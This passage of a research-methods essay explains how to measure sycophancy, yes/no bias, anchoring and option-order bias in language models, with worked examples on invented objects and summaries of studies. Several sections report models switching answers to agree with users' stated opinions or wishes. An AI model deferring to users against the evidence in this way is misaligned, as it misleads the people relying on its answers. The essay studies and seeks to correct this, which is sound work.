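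The sign of the score is informative, but its size is hard to compare across tasks because it uses a ratio of probabilities rather than odds. With rates of 95% and 45% for A, S is log₁₀(0.95 ÷ 0.45) = 0.32. If the researchers had made B the reference answer, the rates would be 55% and 5%, and S would be 1.04 for the same behaviour. The log of the odds ratio is 1.37 either way. The finding that models were more sycophantic when comparing written answers than when judging Reddit posts may therefore depend partly on which answer served as the reference.

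The constant τ can also largely determine the score. Mistral's highest score was 5.97, when the user confidently told it which written answer to choose. If the rates are shares of 500 items, as the definition implies, the lowest possible rate above zero is 0.2%, and no score based on two non-zero rates can exceed 2.7. A score of 5.97 would then mean that Mistral never chose the reference answer when nudged away from it. If τ were 0.001, the same answers would score about 3.

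Bhalla and Gligorić also used reversal as a remedy. They gave the models worked examples in which the first step was to consider what the answer would be if the user had suggested the opposite. On the debate questions, these examples brought most scores close to zero, while a plain instruction not to be sycophantic made some models worse. Haiku, which already leaned against the user, moved further that way.

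### Reversing the question instead of the opinion

Researchers can reverse the wording of a question just as they can reverse a user's opinion. Huang and Zhang, for example, asked both whether an action was wrong and whether it was acceptable. Answering "yes" then means choosing each side in turn, so the same formulas apply. A positive cue effect is now a lean towards "yes", and a negative one is a lean towards "no".

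Cheung, Maier and Lieder (2025) found in *Large language models show amplified cognitive biases in moral decision-making* that language models lean towards answering "no". Dolan (2025) describes their four studies in *New research reveals hidden biases in AI’s moral advice*. In the first, the researchers presented 13 moral dilemmas and 9 conflicts between self-interest and the common good to GPT-4-turbo, GPT-4o, Claude 3.5, Llama 3.1-Instruct and 285 people. Rephrasing a question could reverse a model's advice, while people showed no comparable preference for "no". The bias appeared again in reworded dilemmas and in everyday ones from Reddit.

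The fourth study compared three versions of Llama 3.1 to find the cause of the bias. The version fine-tuned as a chatbot showed it. The version with only pre-training did not, and neither did Centaur, a version fine-tuned on data from psychology experiments. Maier told Dolan that efforts to align the model for chatbot use had "induced" the biases. 404 Media, describing the paper, wrote more cautiously that fine-tuning may introduce and amplify them.

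The cautious version fits the evidence better. Comparing a model with its own base model is the right test, and the Centaur result suggests that chatbot training in particular is the cause. But the comparison covers only one model family and doesn't show which part of that training was responsible. A model that answers at random would also show no lean towards either word, so the base model's lack of a lean means little unless its judgments on the dilemmas were also consistent.

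Calculating the lean from the wrong comparison can even reverse its direction. Braun (2025), in *Acquiescence Bias in Large Language Models*, gave five models questions about legal texts, which have correct answers, and concluded that in English the models favour "no" whatever it means. He compared the number of "no" answers with the number of times a model chose option B in a neutral two-option question. But when the question was "Do you disagree?", "no" meant A. Braun's published counts give these rates of choosing A in English:

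| Model | Neutral question | "Do you agree?" (yes = A) | "Do you disagree?" (no = A) | Lean towards "yes" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 86% | 67% | 41% | +13 points |
| Mistral-Small-24B | 80% | 42% | 22% | +10 points |
| Gemma-2-27B | 88% | 75% | 47% | +14 points |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 52% | 38% | 8% | +15 points |
| GPT-4o | 63% | 42% | 43% | −1 point |

By the reversal formula, four of the five models lean towards "yes" and GPT-4o hardly leans at all. All five chose A less often in both reversed wordings than in the neutral question, and Braun interpreted this as a preference for "no". Position bias could also explain it, because the neutral question always listed A first. Some models may also have misread "disagree", so the lean towards "yes" is uncertain.

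Even a correct reversal can mix several effects. For example, each answer to a yes/no question is a word, a position in the printed list and a verdict. Huang separated these on 18 to 20 moral dilemmas, using ten recent models in 23 configurations. Reversing both the question and the printed order of "yes" and "no" separates the effect of the word from that of its position. Replacing the words with neutral labels such as A and B then isolates any preference for affirming a statement.

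Claude Sonnet 4.5, without extended reasoning, endorsed a course of action 91 percentage points less often when "yes" would endorse it than when "no" would. The word "no" accounted for 70 of these points and position for the other 21. GPT-5.6 Luna without reasoning showed a gap of only 8 points, which was not statistically distinguishable from zero, so an ordinary reversal would have ranked it among the least biased models tested. With neutral labels, however, it leaned 42 points towards the affirmative verdict.

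### What a reversed cue cannot explain

Reversal can show that a model follows a cue, and how strongly, but not why. Suppose the user says they like molpens and the model chooses the molpen. Training may have taught it to agree with users, it may be treating the remark as evidence that molpens are better, or it may be repeating a name it has read. In all three cases, the model would switch to the dravit if the user praised dravits instead.

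Bhatt and Ivanova, in *Estimating and Correcting Yes-No Bias in Language Models*, describe the same problem for people who tend to answer "yes". They may feel social pressure to agree or may be copying the answers they hear most often. In the debates run by Nogueira and colleagues, the simulated users offered facts and examples, so an assistant that changed sides may instead have been persuaded by each argument.

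Researchers have to change something other than the cue's direction to separate these reasons. They can vary who gives the opinion, as Ben Natan and Tsur did with bets between a user and a friend, or whether the opinion carries any information. Højmark and colleagues reversed a belief trained into the model instead of a cue in the prompt, but a reversed choice still shows only that the model acts on the belief.

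## Random cues and cues that carry no information

When a model's answer changes with the user's opinion, the model may be treating that opinion as evidence. Choosing the opinion at random does not rule this out if the prompt doesn't disclose the random choice. An openly random cue can rule it out, because the prompt states that chance picked the option.

### One question, two prompts

Suppose the team in the dravit example flips a coin for each pair of objects, and for one pair it lands on the molpen. A prompt with an ordinary random cue might read:

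> Here are a dravit and a molpen. I like the molpen. Which one do you choose?

The openly random version might read:

> Here are a dravit and a molpen. I flipped a coin to pick one of them, and it came up molpen. Which one do you choose?

The first prompt includes praise for the molpen but doesn't mention the coin flip that decided which object to praise, so a model with no preference could reasonably choose the molpen. The coin flip helps only the team, by making the praise unrelated to the objects' names, their appeal and the preference the team trained. The second prompt makes it clear that the cue carries no information about either object.

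The table shows what three kinds of model would choose. Each has only the tendency named at the top of its column.

| Prompt | Learned preference for dravits | Reasonable updating | Indiscriminate cue-following |
|---|---|---|---|
| No cue | Dravit | No lean | No lean |
| User likes the dravit | Dravit | Dravit | Dravit |
| User likes the molpen | Dravit | Molpen | Molpen |
| Coin came up dravit | Dravit | No lean | Dravit |
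| Coin came up molpen | Dravit | No lean | Molpen |

Real models can mix these tendencies. Suppose a model chooses the object the user praises in 75% of pairs, and the object picked by a coin flip in 60%. Chance is 50%, so praise raises the rate by 25 percentage points and the coin flip raises it by 10. Updating on evidence cannot explain the 10 points. The other 15 depend on the user having an opinion, but they could come from reasonable updating or from a wish to please. The coin flip removes both possible causes, so this comparison cannot separate them.

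Following the coin can also be reasonable. People flip coins to settle choices they don't care about, and a model with no preference might do the same, or might take the user's remark about the coin as a request to follow it. The team can make this less likely by giving the coin another purpose, such as deciding which object to photograph first. It should also ask the model, in a separate conversation, whether the coin flip gives any information about which object is better. A model that doesn't realize the flip is uninformative may follow it for the same reasons it follows an opinion.

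An openly random cue also names one option, so the team should compare it with a bare mention of that option before concluding that the model gives weight to coin flips. In their tests of factual questions, Yao and colleagues had the user say that they had picked an option at random or drawn its letter out of a hat. None of their suggestions made the models less likely to choose the option it named, but they do not discuss the random draw separately.

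### Why chance should pick the option

If the experimenter doesn't pick the cued option at random, the method of picking it can change the switching rate. Suppose a model chooses between four options, and its own answer leads the runner-up by 1 in log-odds and the other two by 3. A cue adds 2 to whichever option it names. The model switches 100% of the time if the cue always names the runner-up, but only 33% of the time if the cue names one of the three rejected options at random, even though the cue has the same effect on log-odds in both experiments.

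Cueing the most plausible wrong answer is a sensible test of how easily a model can be misled, but it also measures how likely the model already was to give that answer. A related problem arises in one of the sycophancy tests in *How reliable are LLMs when it comes to playing dice?* (2026), where the user suggests the wrong answer that a typical human bias about probability would produce. A model that shares the bias might give that answer without any suggestion.

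A choice between invented objects has no wrong answer, but some objects can still appeal more than others. If a team happened to more often praise names that start with a vowel, the preference that Blumer and colleagues found for such names would look like cue-following. Tossing a coin to decide which name to praise prevents this bias, including bias toward features that nobody on the team has thought of.

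When a cue is assigned at random to one of two options, the team can count how often the model chooses the cued option. The example model chooses the dravit 90% of the time when the user praises it, and the molpen 60% of the time when the user praises that. The average is 75%, which is 25 points above chance and matches the cue effect from the reversal formula. The preference for dravits and the position bias cancel out because the cue favors the same option as each bias as often as it favors the other option.

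This balance holds only on average. With 100 pairs, the coin will usually pick the dravit between 40 and 60 times, whereas reversing the cue on every pair gives an exact split. But reversal needs a prompt for every option, so when each item has ten options, drawing one at random takes far fewer prompts. Yao and colleagues drew one wrong option for each question and used it for every suggestion and every model, so differences between the suggestions' effects could not come from the options they named.

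### Can reasonable updating explain deference?

Shapira and colleagues tested how much of models' deference to users comes from a general tendency to update on the content of the prompt. They gave GPT-5.6 Terra, GPT-5.6 Luna, Claude Opus 5 and Claude Sonnet 5 questions from MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice test of academic knowledge. In their main tests, they kept the questions a model answered correctly and added a sentence endorsing a wrong option.

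These questions have correct answers, and the cue was not random in either sense. The researchers used the wrong option that another model, Llama-3.3-70B, ranked most plausible. This probably raised the switching rates, but it does not invalidate comparisons between sources, because every source endorsed the same option.

The models followed the user's opinion more often than the same claim from an unnamed third party. They followed credible sources, such as experts and textbooks, far more often than they followed the user. The result of a lookup tool was especially persuasive, and most models responded almost as strongly when the user reported that result. This suggests that the models did not follow claims only to please the user, because the user's opinion should then have had the largest effect.

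The researchers then had the user and another source each endorse a different wrong option. A second prompt swapped the two options, so neither source benefited from having the more plausible one. When the models changed their answer, they usually switched to the option endorsed by the source that the prompt presented as more trustworthy, often by a large margin.

### What a stated accuracy is worth

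In another test, the prompt said that an independent source was correct 20%, 50% or 90% of the time. Models followed the source more often as this figure rose, so they followed it least at 20%. Whether following it at 20% is reasonable depends on the number of options. If a source is correct with probability a, and its errors fall evenly on the other n − 1 options, its answer multiplies the odds of the named option against any other by:

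a × (n − 1) ÷ (1 − a)

| Stated accuracy | Ten options | Two options |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 81 | 9 |
| 50% | 9 | 1 (no evidence) |
| 20% | 2.25 | 0.25 (evidence for the other option) |

Questions in MMLU-Pro usually have ten options, so a source that is right 20% of the time is twice as accurate as guessing. Its answer is weak evidence for the option it names and should rarely change a confident answer. If a model is 90% sure of one option, with the rest of its probability spread evenly, and the source names another, the model should be undecided between the two only when the source is also 90% accurate. The trend shows that models take account of the stated accuracy, but not that they would ignore a source with 10% accuracy, which is no better than chance.

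With four options, an answer from the almost always wrong stranger in Yao and colleagues' tests is evidence against the option it names, so a reasonable model should move away from that option. None of the 13 models in their main experiment did so, though some larger models discounted the claim. In the chat versions of Qwen2.5 with 14 to 72 billion parameters, the stranger's claim raised the option's log-odds by 3.6 to 4.3 less than a bare mention did. Models can therefore rank sources sensibly and still fail to treat a claim from a source that is almost always wrong as evidence against the option it names.

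A source's stated accuracy is hard to use as a cue when a question has no correct answer, because no source can be right 90% of the time about which invented object is nicer. A coin flip avoids this problem because it doesn't require any claim about accuracy.

### The user as audience

A model might also agree with the user because the user will read the answer. Shapira and colleagues told the models either that the user would see the answer and could respond, or that only a private grader would see it. The user's false claim shifted answers by a similar amount in both cases.

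The models would also have shown no difference if they had ignored the instructions, so the researchers checked for this in two ways. They asked the models who would receive the answer, and they added a game in which one choice earned points only if the user received the response, while the other earned a fixed number of points regardless. In some versions of the game, the best choice depended on who would receive the response.

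The test is good evidence that models were not adjusting their answers to suit the reader. But both prompts said that only factual correctness would affect the score, so there was little to gain from pleasing the user. Training may also have taught the models a habit of agreement that persists when the user is absent.

The same researchers' tests on smaller models are harder to explain as reasonable updating. In some prompts, the user said they wanted an option to be correct, for example because it would help their argument, without claiming that it was. Such a wish is not evidence about a scientific fact. Yet Llama-3.1-8B gave in 57.7% of the time, about as often as it did to ordinary statements of opinion or doubt (57.4%). Qwen2.5-7B gave in more often to wishes (73.6%) than to opinion or doubt (51.3%). A wish would be a less useful test on a question about invented objects, because what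 the user wants can be a good reason to choose one.

### A stubborn model is not a discerning one

Shapira and colleagues also compared how often models adopted a position when it came from the user and when it came from a source described as reliable. For half of the questions, the model's first answer was wrong and the cue named the correct one, so adopting the position was not always a mistake.

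| Model | Adopted the user's position | Adopted the reliable source's position |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 21% | 27% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 78% | 98% |

Opus 5 was reluctant to follow the user, but it was also reluctant to follow a reliable source, including when the source was right. It may therefore look much less sycophantic in the user's column simply because it holds its answers more firmly. Sonnet 5 distinguished more sharply between the user and the reliable source. Its odds of adopting the position were about 14 times higher with the reliable source than with the user, compared with 1.4 times for Opus 5. The figure of 14 is imprecise because 98% is so close to the maximum, but the contrast is large.

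System prompts that discouraged sycophancy lowered both rates together. The researchers found a similar link inside Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B by setting 1,000 of each model's weights to zero. They selected these weights only for their role in giving in to users, and performance on unrelated tasks stayed close to normal. In this experiment, the wrong option was chosen at random, and the table shows how much a claim raised its log-odds.

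| Model and source of the claim | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, user | 5.59 | 3.63 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, reliable source | 6.49 | 3.88 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, user | 16.37 | 9.42 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, reliable source | 24.97 | 15.91 |

The changes weakened responses to reliable sources as well as to users, even when the source was correct. Following a user and following an expert therefore seem to rely partly on the same mechanisms, at least in these two models. In a test with invented objects, a low rate of following the user could likewise mean that the model ignores all cues. Adding an openly random cue and a credible one would help check for this, because a model that can tell them apart should respond only to the credible one.

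### Random numbers as anchors

Psychologists tested people with openly random cues long before anyone tried them on language models. In 1974, Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman described an experiment in which people watched a wheel of fortune stop at a number. They then said whether the percentage of United Nations members that were African countries was higher or lower than that number, and estimated the percentage. Their estimates leaned towards the number on the wheel, although it plainly had nothing to do with the question. This effect is called anchoring, and the number is the anchor.

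Researchers have since given versions of this test to language models. In *Anchors in the Machine*, Valencia-Clavijo (2025) tested six open models with numbers from a wheel or spinner and found mostly positive anchoring, though its strength varied widely between models. Such prompts need careful wording. *Behavioral Economics of AI* (2026) tells the model that a wheel has randomly produced the number 10, but then instructs it to reach its estimate by moving up or down from 10. A model that stays close to 10 may just be following that instruction.

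How much an anchor affects a model's answer seems to depend heavily on what the model knows. In *Recognition, Simulation, and Refusal*, Bose (2026) gave gpt-oss-120B anchors for general-knowledge quantities, which have correct answers, and for invented ones, such as facts about made-up commodities. He scored the results on an index where 0 means the anchor made no difference and 1 means the model essentially repeated it. The median was 0 for general knowledge and between 0.90 and 1.01 for invented quantities. People score about 0.49.

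Bose points out that an index near 1, though it looks like extreme anchoring, may reflect rational use of the anchor, which was the only information the model had about an invented quantity. An openly random anchor would help settle this. If the index fell to 0 when the prompt said the number came from a wheel, the model must have been treating the original anchor as evidence. If the index stayed near 1, reasonable updating could not explain it.

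Imperatrice, Kameneva and colleagues (2026), in *Are AI Decision Models Biased?*, used an openly random number on a question with no factual answer. They asked Jev, a model that returns scores and probabilities instead of text, to sentence a shoplifter to between 3 and 9 months. They began the prompt by saying that someone had tossed two dice and giving the total. They collected 500 responses for each total from 2 to 12.

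Jev's average sentence was 6.25 months when the dice totalled 3 and 6.55 months when they totalled 9. This difference of 0.30 months is about an eighth of the 2.53-month difference in the human study that inspired the test, where legal professionals rolled the dice themselves. Jev's sentences fell slightly as the total rose from 2 to 4 and generally increased only from 5 upwards.

The shift is clearly larger than random variation between runs, and the dice can't be evidence about the crime. But the experiment covers only one model and one shoplifting case, and Jev's developer warns against reading exact values between the levels of its scale. The result could also depend on details of the design. To show how much such details can matter, *Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents* (2026) combines different models, prompts, anchors, questions and rules for outliers into 2,430 versions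 of one anchoring test.

The dice also differ from the coin in the dravit example because they supply a number that an estimate might settle near, while the coin names one of two options. No known study has tested an openly random cue that names an option on invented objects or other tasks with no correct answer. The sentencing result suggests that such a cue could have some effect, but gives little idea of its size.

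## Changing the order and labels of the options

Removing or reversing the cue still leaves the dravit first in every list, so neither control can separate a preference for dravits from position bias. Changing the order of the options can separate the two. For a choice between two objects, this only requires asking about every pair in both orders, in separate conversations.

### Both orders of a pair

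Without a cue, the example model chooses the dravit 65% of the time when it is listed first and 45% when it is listed second. The average is 55%, so the model's preference for the dravit is 5 points above an even split. The position bias is half the difference between the two orders, or 10 points.

Averaging removes the bias from the result, but it also hides how strong the bias was. Suppose a team tests three very different models on many pairs of invented objects, in both orders:

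| Model | Chooses target when it comes first | Chooses target when it comes second | Average | Pairs where the chosen object changes with the order |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always picks the first option | 100% | 0% | 50% | 100% |
| Picks at random | 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| Firmly prefers the target in half the pairs and the other object in the rest | 50% | 50% | 50% | 0% |

All three models look indifferent on average. But the choices of a model that always picks the first option give the team no information about the objects, while the model in the last row strongly prefers one object in every pair. The team therefore needs to report how often the choice changes when the order changes, as well as the average.

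A model's choice can also change by chance when the options are swapped. Suppose the model chooses the target with probability p when it comes first and q when it comes second, and its answers are independent. Swapping the order then changes the chosen object with probability p(1 − q) + q(1 − p). Asking twice in the same order changes it with probability 2p(1 − p) if the target comes first and 2q(1 − q) if it comes second. The flip rate across orders exceeds the average of those two rates by (p − q)².

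For the example model, swapping the order flips the choice 51.5% of the time, and repeating the same prompt flips it 47.5% of the time. Swapping the order therefore adds only 4 points to the flip rate, even though it changes the model's rate of choosing dravits by 20 points. Flip rates are most useful for models that usually give the same answer when a prompt is repeated. For a model whose answers vary more, the difference between p and q is a much more sensitive measure.

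### Content and order parts of a score

Some models give a score for each comparison, or probabilities that a researcher can turn into one. Let s(a,b) be the score when a comes first and b second, with positive values favouring whichever option comes first. Two scores then split into two parts:

content part = ½ [s(a,b) − s(b,a)]

order part = ½ [s(a,b) + s(b,a)]

The content part measures how strongly the model favours a over b, and the order part measures how strongly it favours the first position. Their sum is s(a,b). If the order part is larger in absolute value than the content part, s(a,b) and s(b,a) have the same sign, and the model picks the same position in both orders.

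The score s is the log-odds of choosing the first option. With the dravit first, the example model chooses it 65% of the time, so s(dravit, molpen) = 0.62. With the molpen first, it chooses the molpen 55% of the time, so s(molpen, dravit) = 0.20. The content part is 0.21, which converts to a 55% preference for dravits, and the order part is 0.41, which converts to a 60% preference for the first position. The order part is about twice as large, so the model chooses the first option more often than the second, whichever object is first.

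*Reading Human Preference from Looped Transformer Internal States* (Kirin, 2026) uses this split to correct a result from its first version. Kirin had trained a small network, the evaluator, to tell which of two replies a person had preferred by reading a language model's internal activity. The first version reported 95.2% accuracy, but the preferred reply came first in every test pair.

In a rerun on 8,552 test pairs, the evaluator picked the preferred reply 94.9% of the time when it came first and 19.2% of the time when it came second. In 75.8% of pairs, it picked the first reply in both orders. The part of its scores due to order was on average 1.5 times as large as the part due to content. The content part alone identified the preferred reply 64.7% of the time.

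Averaging the two accuracies gives 57.1%, which is lower than 64.7% because right-or-wrong counts discard the strength of each score. An evaluator that favours the first reply in both orders may still favour it more strongly when it is the better one, and the content part keeps this difference.

The original check for order effects missed a constant bias towards the reply shown first. Kirin had swapped the replies in 100 pairs and found that the two scores moved in opposite directions, with a correlation of −0.94. But adding the same amount to every score leaves a correlation unchanged, so this check could not detect a constant bias.

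Nor did shuffling the training data prevent the lean. The evaluator had seen the replies in random order throughout training, yet the average order part rose and then disappeared over five passes through the data:

| Pass | Accuracy with the preferred reply first | Accuracy from the content part | Average order part |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 83.0% | 63.7% | +0.53 |
| 2 | 94.9% | 64.7% | +1.26 |
| 3 | 88.6% | 65.0% | +0.83 |
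| 4 | 67.0% | 65.3% | −0.04 |
| 5 | 63.0% | 65.3% | −0.12 |

Kirin's first version attributed the peak and collapse to the learning-rate schedule, but the ability to judge the replies hardly changed after the first pass. A team that fine-tunes a model to prefer dravits could make the same mistake by comparing checkpoints in a single order. Although Kirin's pairs have a right answer (the reply a person chose) and the evaluator is not a language model, the split carries over because it uses only the two scores.

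Training data can also teach a model position bias. *Maya a1* (2026), a study of order effects in a model that scores options without writing text, warns that such models can learn to rely on position when the right answer appears in some positions more often than others. If every training example lists the dravit first, a fine-tuned language model could likewise learn to pick the first option without learning anything about dravits.

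### When order makes little difference

Order effects are sometimes small. In *JEV versus LLMs*, Denney and DiGiuseppe (2026) tested Jev, the model from the shoplifting experiment, on pairs of written survey answers. In one study, Jev had to pick the answer that showed more knowledge of interest rates, and in another, the answer that expressed more uncertainty about the US debt ceiling. Swapping the order changed its choice in 8.8% of pairs in the first study and 8.5% in the second. Repeating 493 identical requests changed its choice in only 1.4% of cases, so most of the changes after swapping were not noise.

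In the interest-rate study, Jev leaned towards the second answer by 3.6 points of probability. In the debt-ceiling study, the average lean was only 0.3 points, although nearly as many pairs flipped. The order must have shifted some pairs towards the first answer and others towards the second, so an average lean near zero does not show that order has no effect.

The researchers combined the comparisons into an overall score for each answer, and the scores from the two orders correlated at 0.982. The scores can agree this closely despite the flips because each pools at least twenty comparisons, so the errors largely cancel out. An experiment on a handful of invented objects would not benefit from so much averaging.

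The flips were also concentrated where Jev gave its chosen answer a low probability. Jev could declare a tie, so this probability was sometimes below 50%. In the interest-rate study, those choices flipped 36.6% of the time. They made up a fifth of the pairs but, by the published counts, 84% of the flips. None of the 12,103 pairs where Jev gave its answer a probability above 95% flipped. Choices between invented objects probably resemble the low-probability group, so their flip rate is probably higher than 8.8%.

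Measuring the noise properly requires holding the order fixed. In *The Coin Flip Judge?*, Yagubyan (2026) had two small OpenAI models compare the same two replies 50 times on each of 29 tasks, and reports that 13.6% of verdicts differed from the majority. But Yagubyan randomised the order between runs, so this figure may include order effects. It also depends on whether a verdict of "A" means a particular reply or the reply that came first. If it means the first one, a judge that always chose the same reply would appear to change its verdict about half the time.

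### Four options: 24 orders or four rotations

Four options can appear in 4 × 3 × 2 × 1 = 24 orders. Running all of them balances everything about the order, but it takes 24 times as many prompts, and with five options it would take 120 times as many. A common compromise is to rotate the list, moving the first option to the end each time:

- teal, ochre, mauve, rust
- ochre, mauve, rust, teal
- mauve, rust, teal, ochre
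- rust, teal, ochre, mauve

Every colour now appears once in each position. But the colours keep nearly the same neighbours, and teal comes before ochre in three of the four lists. Suppose a model finds teal and ochre equally acceptable, dislikes the other two, and takes the first acceptable colour it reads. It would choose teal in three lists and ochre in one, so the rotations would make it appear to prefer teal.

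Another set of four orders avoids this at the same cost:

- teal, ochre, rust, mauve
- ochre, mauve, teal, rust
- mauve, rust, ochre, teal
- rust, teal, mauve, ochre

Each colour again appears once in each place, but it also comes before every other colour in exactly two lists and directly after every other colour in one. Statisticians call this arrangement a Williams design. The model now chooses teal and ochre twice each.

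It is unclear how often the difference matters in practice. In *Large Language Models Are Not Robust Multiple Choice Selectors*, Zheng, Zhou and colleagues (2023) tried other sets of orders that put every option in every position once, and found that they removed bias about as well as rotations. But their questions had correct answers, so the model often had a reason to prefer one option regardless of its position.

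Using fewer orders than options leaves some bias. *PageRecall* (2026) describes a system that answers questions about scientific papers and had chosen D for 22 of 50 test questions. The system then answered each question with the options in their original order, in reverse and in one rotation, and a majority vote decided the final answer. Accuracy rose from 84% to 92%, but the system still chose D 20 times. Three orders cannot put each of four options in every position equally often, and a majority vote also hides which answers changed with the order.

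### Is it the letter or the place?

In an ordinary list, the first option is also labeled A, so position bias can be a preference for the place in the list, the letter, or both. *PageRecall*'s method cannot distinguish these preferences because it reordered the option texts but kept the letters in the same order.

To separate them, a team has to break the link between letter and place, for example by printing B before A. Suppose the example model's position bias of 10 points consists of 2 points for the first place and 8 points for the letter A. With no cue, it would choose the dravit at these rates:

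| | Dravit labelled A | Dravit labelled B |
|---|---|---|
| Dravit first | 65% | 49% |
| Dravit second | 61% | 45% |

An ordinary experiment would use only the 65% and 45% cells. Comparing the columns shows the effect of the letter, and comparing the rows shows the effect of the position.

Zheng and colleagues made this kind of comparison on 20 models in 2023. The bias could be large. Moving every correct answer to A raised Llama-30B's accuracy from 53.1% to 68.2%, and moving them all to D lowered it to 41.2%. To find the cause, the researchers measured how much accuracy varied between questions with the correct answer at A, B, C or D. For GPT-3.5-turbo on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, the standard deviation was 5.5 points. Shuffling the letters barely changed it (5.1), but removing them reduced it to 1.0.

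Zheng and colleagues concluded that the option letters were a main cause of the bias and that the effect of an option's position was irregular. In two Llama 2 models, however, removing the letters slightly increased the bias on some tests. Without letters, the model must also write out the option it chooses, so the comparison does not fully isolate the effect of the letters.

Later work has not settled whether the bias comes from the letter or the position. According to *GYROval* (2026), a benchmark of cultural values whose questions have no correct answers, researchers agree that order effects can be large but disagree about their direction. *Do Large Language Models Plan Answer Positions?* (2026) reports that removing letters strengthened the preference for the first position, but the models in that study were writing quiz questions and deciding where to put the correct answer, which may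 work differently from choosing an option. A team does not need to know the source of the bias to remove it, because moving the option texts between fixed letters balances letter and position together.

### Estimating the bias cheaply

Zheng and colleagues also proposed PriDe, a method that avoids permuting every question. It assumes that the probability of answering with a letter is proportional to the model's bias towards that letter multiplied by its belief in the option beside it. Taking logarithms turns the product into a sum. If a researcher rotates the options through all the letters and averages the log probabilities for each letter, each letter is paired with each option once, so the beliefs add the same amount to every average. Any differences between the averages are then due to the bias.

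In the dravit example, the average log-odds in favour of the first option, A, is 0.41. If the team asks about a new pair in one order only and the model chooses option A 70% of the time, the log-odds for that pair are 0.85. Subtracting 0.41 leaves 0.44, so the corrected rate is about 61%.

For 1,000 questions with four options each, testing all 24 orders would take 24,000 prompts, and testing only the four rotations would take 4,000. Rotating 5% of the questions and using the results to correct the rest would take 1,150. This correction requires the model's probabilities, or enough repeated runs to estimate them, and it assumes that the bias is the same for every question.

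The bias that Zheng and colleagues measured carried over fairly well between school subjects. It may not carry over between kinds of invented object, since GPT-5 Mini's bias differed between names and cities in Blumer and colleagues' tests. Fine-tuning can also change the bias, so the base model and the fine-tuned model need separate estimates. With two options, asking every question in both orders only doubles the number of queries and doesn't require assuming that the bias carries over. Telling the model about the problem does not work well. When Zheng and colleagues told GPT-3.5-turbo that the options were in random order and asked it to be fair, the standard deviation rose from 5.5 to 6.1.

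### Do newer models still have the bias?

*On the Position Bias of Large Language Models* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) repeats the test of moving the correct answer, using newer models and the same MMLU questions. The table gives the accuracy gap, in percentage points, between the best and worst positions for the correct answer.

| Model | Answering directly | Asked to think step by step |
|---|---|---|
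| Qwen3-1.7B | 15.3 | 5.1 |
| Qwen3-32B | 7.8 | 2.9 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 1.6 | 3.4 |
| DeepSeek-V4 | 8.1 | 1.5 |
| GPT-5.2 | 3.6 | 3.6 |

The gaps are mostly smaller in larger models and after step-by-step reasoning, but they also depend on details of the prompt. Adding five solved examples raised the gap for Qwen3-1.7B to 56.9 points when it answered directly. GPT-5.2 had a gap of 20.8 points in Chinese even with step-by-step reasoning. Li and colleagues describe models with extended reasoning as almost immune to the bias.

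This immunity may not extend to questions without correct answers. A model that knows the answer will usually choose it wherever it appears among the options, so a test of knowledge can hide a bias that would decide a closer choice. *Bits or permutations?* (2026) summarises a study of four models by Tamba, who could detect position bias only when a model's accuracy was between about 60% and 95%. Above that range, the model was right too often for the bias to show. Claude Haiku 4.5 showed its strong lean towards the first option in the choice between baby names, where there was no right answer to mask it.

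In *AI Achieves a Perfect LSAT Score* (2026), shuffling the options changed the result on 0.5 to 6.2% of law-school admission questions for leading models and 25 to 30% for small ones. About as many answers went from right to wrong as from wrong to right. The paper interprets this balance as a sign of random responding, but a model that favours one position would produce it too, because a random shuffle moves the correct answer into that position as often as it moves it out. The paper's letter counts are better evidence against a position bias, because they did not differ significantly from an even spread.

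### Two identical options

Another control gives the model the same option twice. The two copies differ only in position or label, so any preference for one must be a bias toward its position or label.

Zhao, Wang and Chen (2026), in *Debiasing as a Measurement Intervention*, ran this control while studying how language models judge pairs of answers. Claude Sonnet 4.6 made 1,200 comparisons between identical answers and DeepSeek V4-Flash made 400, and every comparison ended in a tie. When the answers were the same in substance but only one had citations, the order did affect the verdicts. The researchers concluded that the citations had triggered the order effect and that the models had no general position bias.

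The control is too weak to support the second half of that conclusion. The models could answer "tie", which is easy when two texts match word for word. An experiment that forces a choice between a dravit and a molpen doesn't allow that answer. The control also doesn't show whether order matters when answers differ in something other than citations, such as wording. Zhao and colleagues did not run it on GPT-5.5, the third commercial model in their study.

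A stronger version would remove the option of a tie and add pairs that are equivalent but not identical, such as two differently worded descriptions of the same dravit. Forcing a choice between identical options measures the bias when their content gives no reason to prefer either one. The reworded pairs show whether an ordinary difference in wording is enough to trigger or change that bias.

### What reordering does not remove

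Permuting the options balances their positions but doesn't remove a model's preference for an option's content. *Gated Against One Model, Open to the Next* (2026) demonstrates this with legal questions that have correct answers. The researchers hid the question, showed three models only the options, and put the correct one in each of the four positions in turn. Scores stayed within 2.2 percentage points of those in the original order, so the models were responding to something about the correct options themselves. Invented objects can have such features too. A model that favours names beginning with a vowel will choose them in every order, so the comparison with the base model is still needed.

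Reordering the options can also show that their order was not the main problem. Liu, Bien and colleagues (2026), in *Stance Drift*, had a model write an argument for a given stance on a debate topic, then had the same model read the argument in a new conversation and identify the stance from five options. When the given stance was a plain "agree", GPT-4o-mini identified it only 10.8% of the time. Averaging its answers over five random orders of the options did not substantially improve its overall results, so most of the errors must have had another cause. However, five random orders do not fully balance the positions of the options, and shuffling a scale that runs from strong agreement to strong disagreement may itself make the scale harder to read.

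### Cues that name a letter and cues that name an option

When the prompt contains a cue, the effect of reordering the options depends on whether the cue names an option's letter or its content. Suppose the options are "A. ochre, B. teal" in one list and "A. teal, B. ochre" in the other. If the user says "I think it is B", the cue refers to teal in the first list and ochre in the second. If the user says "I think it is teal", the cue refers to the same colour in both lists, but that colour has a different letter in each.

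The table shows what five kinds of model would choose. Each has only the tendency named in its row.

| Model | "It is B", teal at B | "It is B", teal at A | "It is teal", teal at B | "It is teal", teal at A |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Repeats a letter it has just read | Teal | Ochre | No lean | No lean |
| Repeats a colour it has just read | No lean | No lean | Teal | Teal |
| Chooses the option the user means | Teal | Ochre | Teal | Teal |
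| Always chooses B | Teal | Ochre | Teal | Ochre |
| Prefers teal | Teal | Teal | Teal | Teal |

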